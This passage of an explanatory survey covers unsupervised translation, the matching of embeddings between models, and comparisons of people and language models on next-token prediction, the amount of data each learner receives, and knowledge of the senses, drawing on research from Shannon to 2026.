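Even the Chinese score is remarkable for a program that had no Chinese–English translations. But Wikipedia made the task easier, because its editions in different languages cover many of the same subjects. For English and Italian, the program scored 66.2% with Wikipedia text and 45.1% with text from general websites. Conneau and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the choice of text.

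In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tried the same program on other languages. From English, it scored 47% for Polish, 45% for Hungarian and 33% for Turkish, but less than 0.1% for Finnish, Estonian and Greek. Using a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words made no difference. The program scored 30% between Estonian and Finnish, which are closely related. It also failed on English and Spanish when the two came from different types of text, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents.

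Søgaard and colleagues also checked the method's assumption that words have the same neighbours in different languages. They took the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations, and linked each word to its nearest neighbour in the same language. The pattern of links in English didn't match the pattern in German.

Finnish text does contain enough information to match it with English, but the earlier program usually failed to find it. About one run in ten, from a different random start, did as well on Finnish, Estonian and Greek as on Turkish. The program that used sorted lists averaged 33% for English and Finnish over ten runs, on a test where the rotation program had never reached 2%. The problem may be more fundamental when the two texts are about different subjects, because words with the same meaning then appear near different words in each text.

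### Translating sentences

Translating text word by word from a list of word translations gives poor results. When Conneau and colleagues used their list to translate Esperanto this way, *mi*, which means "I", came out as "sorry".

Two systems that could translate whole sentences appeared in late 2017. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2017) described one, a network that started from matched embeddings and was trained in two ways. It learned to repair damaged sentences in each language, which taught it what good sentences look like. It also translated French sentences into rough English, then learned to recover the original French. The original was correct even when the English was bad, so the network always had a reliable target. As the rough translations improved, they became better training material.

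Researchers score such systems from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. This system scored 15.6 from French to English. The other, described in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (Lample, Conneau and colleagues, 2017), scored 15.1 from English to French. Within a few months, *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) reported a score of 28.1 on a standard English–French test. *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2019) then reported 22.5 from English to German, half a point more than the winning system in a 2014 competition, which had learned from human translations.

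These scores are for related languages with plenty of similar text. *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (Kim, Graça and Ney, 2020) compared methods on ten translation tasks and found that differences in language or subject matter hurt performance severely. In all its experiments, a system trained with 50,000 translated sentences did better than the best system trained without any. Today's chatbots translate far better than any of these systems, but they have almost certainly seen translations in training, so they are weaker evidence of what a system can learn from unpaired text.

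### English and its disguised copy

All these programs were built to match languages. A language model only learns to predict words, so it isn't obvious that a model trained on two languages would connect them. Real languages share names and numerals, which might help. To remove that help, researchers have trained models on English and a disguised copy of it.

In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) made "Fake-English" by replacing every character of English Wikipedia with another that occurred in none of their other texts. They trained a BERT network, which predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, on English and Fake-English. Then they trained it further on pairs of Fake-English sentences labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. It labelled 78.0% of pairs correctly in Fake-English and 77.5% in ordinary English, although none of its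 labelled training examples were in ordinary English.

Another network, trained on Fake-English and Spanish, scored 70.9% on Spanish. The score fell to 62.5% when K and colleagues shuffled the words in its original training sentences. It fell to 35.4%, little better than guessing among three answers, when they replaced the Spanish training text with random words that matched real Spanish only in word frequency.

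Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, used a much smaller network to study which parts of the experiment were essential. They trained the network on an easy English version of the New Testament and a copy with a different set of tokens. The word with the closest embedding in the other version was the correct match 88% of the time.

The two versions were still linked in three ways besides their shared structure. The network used the same embeddings for positions in a sentence, and the same special tokens, such as the one that marks a hidden word. BERT's training also sometimes replaces a word with a random one, which could come from the other version. Giving each version its own position embeddings, with no other change, cut word translation accuracy from 88% to 40%. Removing all three links cut it to 18%, and to zero in a much larger network.

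Dufter and Schütze suggest that a small network merges the versions because it has too little room to learn them separately. Word order mattered even more. When they reversed every sentence in the copy, word translation accuracy dropped to 1%, though each word still had the same neighbours and the network predicted its training text almost as well. It also mattered that the copy contained the same verses as the original. When half of the New Testament was in ordinary English and the other half was in the disguised version, accuracy was 28%.

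Later work suggests the result is less general. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) found little carry-over between copies of English when a model saw equal amounts of each, and more when one copy dominated. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tested whether facts that a model learned in one copy were available in the other. The score for shared knowledge was −2.6%, effectively none, and a model with 7 billion weights reached only −1.5%. The embeddings of the two copies had similar shapes, and a simple linear transformation could largely align them, but the model had not aligned them itself.

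This resembles the situation of the thousand-year visitor to the Thai library, who is fluent in Thai but can't translate it. The model had learned both versions of English, and its weights contained the information needed to match them. Predicting the next word didn't require that information, because no text switched from one version to the other.

Models trained on real pairs of languages do connect the two languages, but the benefits are mixed. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained models on English and one other language. In the models' later layers, a sentence and its translation usually produced similar activity. But adding English improved prediction only for French. It made little difference for German and made prediction slightly worse for Arabic and Chinese.

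Models trained separately on different languages can also learn matching patterns. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) took small models that had each learned a single language, and used about 4,000 translated sentences to calculate a rotation between each pair of models. With the rotation, they could identify the correct translation of a new sentence 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. They also took the English model's internal activity for one country, rotated it, and put it into the German model in place of its activity for another country. This raised the probability of the first country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for random activity. However, they needed translations to find the rotation, and didn't test whether a program could find it without them.

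### Matching one model's embeddings to another's

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a program that does find such a match without pairs, though only between models that process text in the same language. Each model turns a whole passage into a single embedding, a list of numbers, and different models produce incompatible lists for the same passage. Vec2vec received a million embeddings from each of two models, with the two sets computed from different passages, and learned to convert one kind into the other. Its training rewarded conversions that looked like genuine embeddings, kept the similarities between passages, and returned to the original embedding when converted back.

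Jha and colleagues then converted the embedding of a new passage and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right one. Some pairs of models were built from the same earlier network, and for those the unconverted embeddings already worked almost perfectly. For the other pairs, the nearest candidate was essentially never right without conversion, but was right between 82% and 100% of the time with vec2vec.

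Jha and colleagues trained their method on questions and answers from Wikipedia. On medical records, its scores for the harder pairs of models ranged from 1% to 60%. It was also weaker with CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text, where scores ranged from 0% to 72%. Cutting one side of the training data to 50,000 embeddings lowered the score for one pair from 92% to 81%, and with only 10,000 the score fell to 1%. Training was unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result.

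They present vec2vec as evidence for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on one representation of the world as they improve. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that common measures of similarity rise simply because networks get bigger. After they corrected for this, models of different kinds of data still placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances, and most of the similarity in overall layout disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove that similarity, so the question is still open.

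In the three-word example, two sources that agree only about neighbours would both put *dog* near *cat* and far from *stone*. But the reader would lose the difference between 4 and 4.5, and so couldn't tell *dog* from *cat*.

### Sharks, salmon and whales

Matching can also use facts instead of distances, and some researchers hope to apply this to animal communication. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues illustrate the idea with Welsh. A reader has four English sentences: "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small crustaceans). The three Welsh sentences are *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*.

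*Bwytaodd* occurs in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, and *sharks* is the only English word that does, so the two probably match. *Eog* is the other thing that sharks eat, so it means "salmon", and *bennog* must mean "herring". The reader also learns that Welsh puts the verb first. *Siarc* looks like *shark*, which helps, but the same reasoning would work with invented words.

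Symmetry can make the matching ambiguous here too. Suppose the only facts are that rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock. Three different ways of assigning three unknown words to these objects make every sentence true, and hearing the sentences more often wouldn't help a learner choose between them.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a limit on the error in a simple model of this kind:

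error ≤ O( log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m) )

n is the number of things the known language describes, and r is the number the unknown language describes. d is the average number of facts about each thing, m is the number of sentences, and α measures how closely the two languages agree about the facts, with a maximum of 1. The O means that the formula omits a constant factor. The second term shrinks as the reader collects more sentences. The first term depends on symmetries that more sentences can't remove, but it shrinks when there are more facts about each thing, so a richer language should be easier to match.

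Another problem is that whales presumably don't talk about the things that fill English books. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest using an English language model to judge which translations are plausible, a method that doesn't require the two bodies of text to resemble each other. For example, GPT-3 gave "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". A wrong translation rule should produce a lot of nonsense, so the model could be used to reject it.

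The theory assumes that an accurate translation exists and that somebody has already turned the animal's sounds into text. The paper's experiments used randomly generated languages, one of them with only nine things to talk about. The results support the mathematics, but they can't show that whales say anything English could express.

### What a little known meaning adds

One known word would settle the symmetrical version of *dog*, *cat* and *stone*. A few known words also help a lot with real languages. An earlier program by Artetxe and colleagues did about as well from 25 known word pairs as other programs did from full dictionaries. With embeddings of 300 numbers, 25 pairs leave the rotation undetermined in the other 275 dimensions, so the program still had to find most of the match from patterns in the two languages.

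The known pairs can be found without a dictionary, from words that two languages spell identically, many of them names. Using these words, Søgaard and colleagues raised the score for English and Finnish from almost zero to 28%, and for English and Greek to 43%. Another version of the method started from numerals alone. The visitor in the Thai library who worked out the digits from the page numbers would have a similar starting point.

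When Artetxe and colleagues added 100,000 translated sentences to the training data of their 2017 system, its score for translating French sentences into English rose from 15.6 to 21.8.

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether language models could translate between English and Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers. They gave the models a grammar of Kalamang written in English, a word list and a small set of translated sentences. Kalamang has almost no presence on the web, so the models are unlikely to have learned it in training. The translations were scored with chrF, which measures how much their short strings of letters overlap with those of a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models' best scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024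 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro model translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

People often cite Kalamang translation as a case of a model learning a language from a book. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tested which parts of the book were useful by giving a model the whole book, only its translated example sentences, or everything except those sentences. In one case, the examples alone led to more accurate grammar than the explanations did. In another, only the model given just the examples came close to translating a phrase about coconut leaves, though it lost "father's family" and "one hundred" from the same sentence. The model given the book without the examples got "one hundred" right but couldn't translate *walorkawat*, the word for the leaves. The team had no Kalamang speaker, so it couldn't judge how good the translations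 into Kalamang were.

The Kalamang test gives the model the connections between the two languages, which the matching programs have to find. A good score therefore shows that a model can use known meanings well, but it is little evidence of whether the model can learn from foreign text alone.

### What the known language contributes

The matching programs are a partial counterexample to Bender's claim that a reader needs external information. They needed no pictures, shared words or bilingual pages. Nothing in the English text shows which Spanish word means "dog", so the programs had to work that out from the pattern of the Spanish text. If form reflected nothing about the world people write about, there would be no reason for two languages to have similar patterns, and no program could match them.

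Bender could fairly answer that the English is external information. The programs don't depend on anyone understanding English. They would match Thai with Finnish in the same way, and the resulting dictionary would be useless to a visitor who knew neither. Matching can only transfer an existing connection between words and things from one language to another. A model that starts with random weights has no language it already understands to match with, so these results don't explain how it could learn what the words of its first language refer to.

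The known side may not have to be a language. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) applies the sum from the three-word example to unpaired pictures and words. Matchings that made the distances between pictures agree well with the distances between words also tended to pair the right pictures with the right words. This is similar to the test with unlabelled photographs that Bender and Koller called "ridiculous". The unpaired photographs contain some of the missing evidence, though the weak vec2vec results with CLIP suggest that matching pictures to text is harder than matching one body of text to another.

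## People and models compared on prediction, data and knowledge of the senses

Neither a baby nor a model with random weights has a first language to compare a new one to. Researchers have compared people and models on how well they predict text, how much language they need, and what they know about things they have never sensed.

### Guessing the next letter

The American mathematician Claude Shannon tested people on prediction long before anyone had a good model to compare them with. In the game described in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), a player guesses a hidden passage one letter at a time. After a wrong guess, the experimenter gives the right letter and the player moves on. One player guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly, or 69%. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables. Similarly, the first syllable of each word was the hard one to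 predict in the speech played to the babies in Saffran's study.

In a second version, the player keeps guessing until the letter is right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. In a passage of 102 letters and spaces, the player needed one guess for 79 of them and two for eight. Shannon pointed out that the list of numbers contains the same information as the passage, because an identical twin who guessed exactly as the player did could turn the numbers back into letters. He could therefore use such lists to estimate how much information English carries per letter.

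The number of guesses a player needs for each letter gives only a range for the uncertainty, because different probabilities can produce the same record. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right the rest of the time. If every letter is an 80–20 choice, the uncertainty is 0.72 bits per letter. If six letters in ten are certain and the other four are even choices between two letters, the average is 0.4 bits. When players knew the preceding 100 letters, their first guess was right 80 times in 100, and Shannon put the uncertainty of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. A random choice among 26 letters and a space has an uncertainty of about 4.75 bits.

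Shannon wanted to measure English, and he used people as predictors because they knew more about the language than any table of letter frequencies contained. He proved the lower figure only for an ideal predictor, and he had no machine to show how far these people were from ideal.

### People against small models

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, ran a similar game with the tokens of ordinary web text. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses, seeing the correct token after each one, and were right 29% of the time. On the same text, GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million weights did better than every player.

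Tokens are awkward for people, who don't normally cut words into the pieces a model uses. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. That may be because the players struggled with the pieces, or because the change removed many rare names that models have learned and people haven't.

Accuracy takes no account of how confident a predictor was, whereas perplexity does. But nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues worked them out from simpler questions. In a second game, 54 people saw the beginning of a text and two possible next tokens, one of them correct, and gave the probability that the first was the right one. Suppose the true next word is *mat* and the only alternatives are *rug* and *sofa*. If a player thinks each of these is half as likely as *mat*, the player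 must be giving *mat* a probability of 1/(1 + ½ + ½), or 0.5. In general, if r(x, y) is the probability of x divided by the probability of y, the player's probability for the true token y is

h(y) = 1 / Σₓ r(x, y)

The sum covers every token, including y. To avoid asking 50,000 questions about each word, the researchers drew the alternatives from a small GPT-2 model and weighted the answers to correct for this sampling.

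*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, an early version of the study by Buck, Fabien and Lawrence, reports that people did worse on perplexity than every model tested, even a two-layer toy model. This result is less certain than the one for accuracy, because the calculation assumes that all the players have the same probabilities in mind. Players also had only eleven values to choose from, between 1% and 99%, so they couldn't express near-certainty, and some found the scoring hard to understand. On the other hand, sampling so few alternatives tends to make perplexity look lower than it is.

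The result also differs from Shannon's, whose players predicted better than the new ones. At an average of 4.5 characters per token, his range corresponds to a perplexity between about 7 and 60. But in that experiment his players could consult tables of letter frequencies and a dictionary, and they were guessing the text of a biography rather than web pages.

### The objection about practice

Commenters on the early version objected that the contest was unfair because hardly anyone has practised guessing tokens, whereas the people who lose to a Go program have trained at Go for years. A brain might also predict speech very well without the person being able to use those predictions to choose an answer on a web page. One reader compared the test to attaching GPT-3 to a robot body, making it play the game through a camera and a mouse without practice, and concluding that it can't predict text.

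Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours. They scored between 26% and 32%, no better than the other players. This suggests people don't improve quickly, but five hours is very little compared with a model's training.

Another reader suggested that prediction includes two skills: anticipating what someone will mean, and guessing which of several equivalent phrases they will use. People need the first skill but rarely the second. Someone who correctly expects a refusal gets no credit for guessing "no" if the writer chose "absolutely not". A model has to learn such preferences because its training penalises it for poor predictions on every token. People could therefore be better than a model at anticipating meaning and still lose the game because they are worse at guessing the wording.

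This would also explain how GPT-2 could predict text better than people yet give the useless reply to the plea about the bear. A person needs only one good continuation to write a sensible answer, but to predict well, a model needs good probabilities for all the continuations a writer might have chosen. It can get most of those probabilities right and still produce nonsense when it has to pick one continuation. A high prediction score is therefore weak evidence of understanding, and a person's low score doesn't show that the person understands less.

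### Prediction in ordinary reading

Reading is a fairer test, because adults have practised it for most of their lives. People read a word faster when they expect it, so psychologists can compare reading times with the probabilities a model gives to the same words.

For some years, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. According to Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, studies since about 2022 have shown the reverse, with further improvements in models making the match worse because the models predicted words better than readers did. This partly answers the objection about practice. Reading times are indirect evidence, though, because readers also slow down for reasons other than surprise.

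Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch to memory. A model with enough training can complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with *Tupelo*, a fact that many readers never knew or have forgotten. Models also keep an exact record of the text in their input. When a passage repeats, they give each repeated word a probability close to 1. People predict the repeated words less accurately, and their reading speeds up less than it would with perfect recall.

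People struggle with "The old man the boat", where *man* turns out to be the verb. Language models have only mild difficulty with it, perhaps because they can keep several readings of a sentence open at once. Oh and Linzen therefore recommend that researchers who want to study human prediction train models on less text and give them memory that fades.

Not every measure shows the same reversal. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares models' predictions with the words people gave to complete 3,085 unfinished sentences. At least 100 people completed each sentence. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", their most common answers included *hive*, *swarm* and *wasp*. Larger models matched people's answers better than smaller ones did, and depended less on which words often occur together. But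 even the best model matched them only moderately, giving a probability of about 0.25 to words that three in four people had given.

The largest model in that test had 2.8 billion weights, so the trend might not continue in much larger ones. Also, a completion shows which word a person thinks of first, while a reading time shows how easily the person reads a word that someone else chose. A model that has learned where Elvis was born can therefore predict reading times poorly and still complete the sentence about bees sensibly.

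### How much language each learner gets

Estimates of how much language people take in vary widely, but all are far less than the amount of text used to train a large model. The table draws on *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026), Oh and Linzen, and Xie and Alanwar. It also includes the limits for BabyLM, an annual competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, from *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025).

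| Learner | Words received | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Child by age three | At most about 30–40 million | Frank |
| Child by age twelve | At most about 100 million | Oh and Linzen |
| Adult by age twenty | 30–400 million | Xie and Alanwar |
| BabyLM model, main track | At most 100 million, or 1 billion counting repeats | Charpentier and colleagues |
| Llama 3 (2024) | About 15 trillion | Oh and Linzen |

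Llama 3's total is 150,000 times the twelve-year-old's, so it hardly matters that it is counted in tokens rather than words. A person who read for twelve hours a day at 238 words a minute, a normal speed for English non-fiction, would need about 240,000 years to read 15 trillion words and about 19 months to read 100 million. A visitor to the Thai library would read more slowly, but could still finish a BabyLM model's text in a few years.

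The BabyLM text for the main track includes 29 million words of transcribed conversation with children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles. Most of the rest comes from a simplified version of Wikipedia and from dialogue. One of the tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that on 6 May 2026 the best English score in that year's new multilingual track was 80.75%, where guessing would give 50%. In the 2020 study that introduced the test, individual people chose the sentence marked as grammatical about 89% of the time.

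A model can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, without images or social interaction. Wilcox and colleagues, in *Bigger is not always better* (2025), draw a similar conclusion from the first round of the competition, but add that the models don't yet learn in a way a person plausibly could. Most of them go through their text several times, and they receive it already divided into words. In the third round, many teams ordered the text by difficulty, but changing the network or the training task worked better.

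These small models are much worse at learning something new from their prompt. The organisers had hoped to replace some tests that require extra training with simple prompts, but found that the models hadn't seen enough text for this to work reliably. According to earlier research they cite, larger models develop the mechanism for learning from a prompt only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child who has heard far less language than that may hear a new word a few times at the zoo and use it the next day.

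### Children speed up

Frank, who also worked on the 1,000-word invented languages, has measured how much faster word learning becomes as children grow. He used parents' reports on 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In a simplified form of his model, the odds that a child of age t says a particular word are

odds = C × t^κ

The odds are the probability that the child says the word divided by the probability that the child doesn't. C depends on the child and the word, and κ shows whether learning speeds up. If κ were 1, a child who had heard 10% more language would have 10% higher odds. Frank's estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at the lowest estimate, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7 between 20 and 22 months.

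He then trained GPT-2 networks on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. The networks' κ was close to 1, so they didn't speed up in the same way.

Part of the reason may be that children's memory and attention mature. Frank also suggests that children use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones, as the reader did with *ongchoi*. If so, much of what an older child gets from a sentence depends on earlier learning. The study can't separate these explanations, because it fits curves to existing records instead of running an experiment with children. The measures also differ, since parents reported what children said, while Frank measured how well the networks predicted each word.

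### Which words come first

In 2022 Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen compared the order in which children and models learn words. They defined a word's age of acquisition in children as the age by which half of them say it. For a model, they used the point when its average penalty for the word had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its lowest value.

*Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* (Fyshe, 2025) gives examples of how the early words of children and language models differ. Children's early words include *mommy*, *hi* and *yum yum*, while the models' include *on*, *you* and *his*. The models learned words mostly in order of frequency, so function words came early. Children tend to begin with words for people and things that matter to them.

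Some of this difference comes from how Chang and Bergen measured learning, which was by what children say and what models predict. A toddler who never says *his* may still expect to hear it in the right place, and a model that predicts *his* correctly may have learned little about possession. But the order in which children and models learn words also fits their input. Nobody can teach a child *of* by pointing to an object, whereas a model receives only words and reduces its prediction error fastest by learning the common ones.

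Training on child-sized text hasn't made the order in which models learn words much more informative about children. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested whether this order helped predict when children learn each word. The order added nothing useful to a prediction based on the word's frequency, grammatical class and concreteness. The study also trained models on the language around individual children and compared them with reports of what 20 children could say. The models had a slight advantage in picking out the words a particular child knew, but a simple count of word frequency did slightly better.

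### Colours that a learner has never seen

People blind from birth are often the best human comparison for a text-only model's knowledge of the visible world. Xie and Alanwar suggest that such a model learns what things look like from language, much as a blind person learns the appearance of animals, and that colour is the hardest part to learn.

Their comparison draws on a 2019 study in which Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested 20 adults blind from birth. The participants put animals in order of size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially on everything except colour.

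In Kim, Elli and Bedny's study, blind people's mistakes suggested that they were reasoning from the kind of animal and where it lives. For example, they could infer that a bat has fur because it is a mammal, though knowing this helps much less with its colour. If they had mainly relied on remembering what sighted people told them, such as that elephants are grey, they should have known colour best, because it was the easiest feature for sighted people to put into words when asked to describe the animals.

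In 2021 Kim, Bedny and two colleagues found that blind people understood colour better than their knowledge of particular colours would suggest. They were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but both groups thought two bananas were more likely than two cars to be the same colour, and gave similar reasons. The blind participants had acquired this knowledge of colour's conceptual role without ever seeing a colour.

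It doesn't follow that a learner with only text could do the same, because blind people have handled cats, combs and fruit, heard birds fly past and talked all their lives with people who responded to them. When they infer that a bat has fur, they know how fur feels. Their position is close to a text-only learner's only for colour, and even there they have felt the warmth of sunlight and learned why people paint things.

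A model has read far more descriptions than a blind person has heard, which should help it with particular facts such as the colour of a flamingo. However, Oh and Linzen note that most people probably learn the usual colour of bananas by looking at them. Writers have little reason to mention what their readers can see for themselves, so they may say least about the most familiar things.

### Ratings of sight, smell and movement

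Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' knowledge across a wider range of senses. They took 4,442 words that people had already rated on many scales, including how pleasant each thing is, how much people experience it by sight or smell, and how much they use their hands or feet with it. They asked models from OpenAI and Google for the same ratings.

The models matched people best on scales unrelated to the senses or movement, such as pleasantness, less well on scales for the senses, and least well on scales for movement. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on the visual scales. This fits the idea that images supply something text lacks, but the models also differed in other ways. Newer models might do better.

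The ratings test what a model knows about people's experience, not whether it has that experience. A text-only model can learn that people hear thunder and smell coffee because writers say so. Similarly, a blind person could correctly say how much people use their eyes to recognise a rainbow. The model's weakness on movement suggests that text contains less about how people use their bodies, or that models had learned less of what it does contain.

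### What a second channel adds

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues showed that a network can learn what some words refer to from a modest link between words and sights. They used 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network received still frames and transcripts of the speech, and learned which frames and transcripts belonged together. When the researchers gave it a word such as *ball* and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they mismatched the frames and the speech before training, the network did little better than chance.

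The recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking life, so learning the names of common objects doesn't seem to require a vast amount of experience. The network's task was easier than the child's because the transcripts had already divided the speech into words, but harder because the network couldn't reach for objects or ask about them.

Pictures haven't brought similar gains in language skill at this scale. In the third BabyLM competition, models trained on text and images generally scored lower than those trained on text alone. Charpentier and colleagues consider such models difficult to train. The competition's design may also have contributed, since half of these models' training words came from image captions, which left less ordinary text. Moeser's students benefited from pictures that mirrored the grammar, but a caption that names a dog in a photograph rarely explains the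 order of the words around "dog".

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, examined the inner workings of networks to see how they connect words with the surroundings in which they are spoken. They used transcripts of conversations with children that include notes about the scene, such as "takes book from mother". The network received *book* in a note and *book* in speech as two unrelated tokens, so it had to learn the connection. It started from random weights and was trained only to predict the next token.

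One experiment tested whether a network connects a note about an object with the spoken word for it. It measured the network's prediction loss on the spoken word *book* after "I love this", when a preceding note mentioned either a new book or a different object, such as a toy. Across 100 nouns, with ten sentence frames for each, the matching note made the spoken word much easier to predict. Early in training, the effect was strongest for pairs of tokens that often appeared in the same stretch of text. Later the effect kept growing while that relationship weakened, so how often the two appeared together can't fully explain it.

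In a 12-layer transformer, the connection depended mainly on a few attention heads around the seventh and eighth layers. Attention heads are components that copy information from one position in the text to another. When the researchers switched off the heads that carried information from the note to the place just before the spoken word, the probability of the right word fell by roughly half. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. An LSTM, an older type of network, never learned to use the notes in this way. It has to compress all the earlier text into a single summary, while a transformer can retrieve information directly from the note.

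The notes are still text, written by people who saw the scene, so this version of the experiment shows that a network can connect one set of symbols with another. Wu and colleagues accept this, and they repeated the test with photographs and conversations about them. They used a separate network, trained only on images, to turn each photograph into lists of numbers. The connection appeared again but was weaker.

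Unlike in the experiments with English and its disguised copy, a note or a photograph came just before the speech about it, so the network could predict the speech better by connecting the two.
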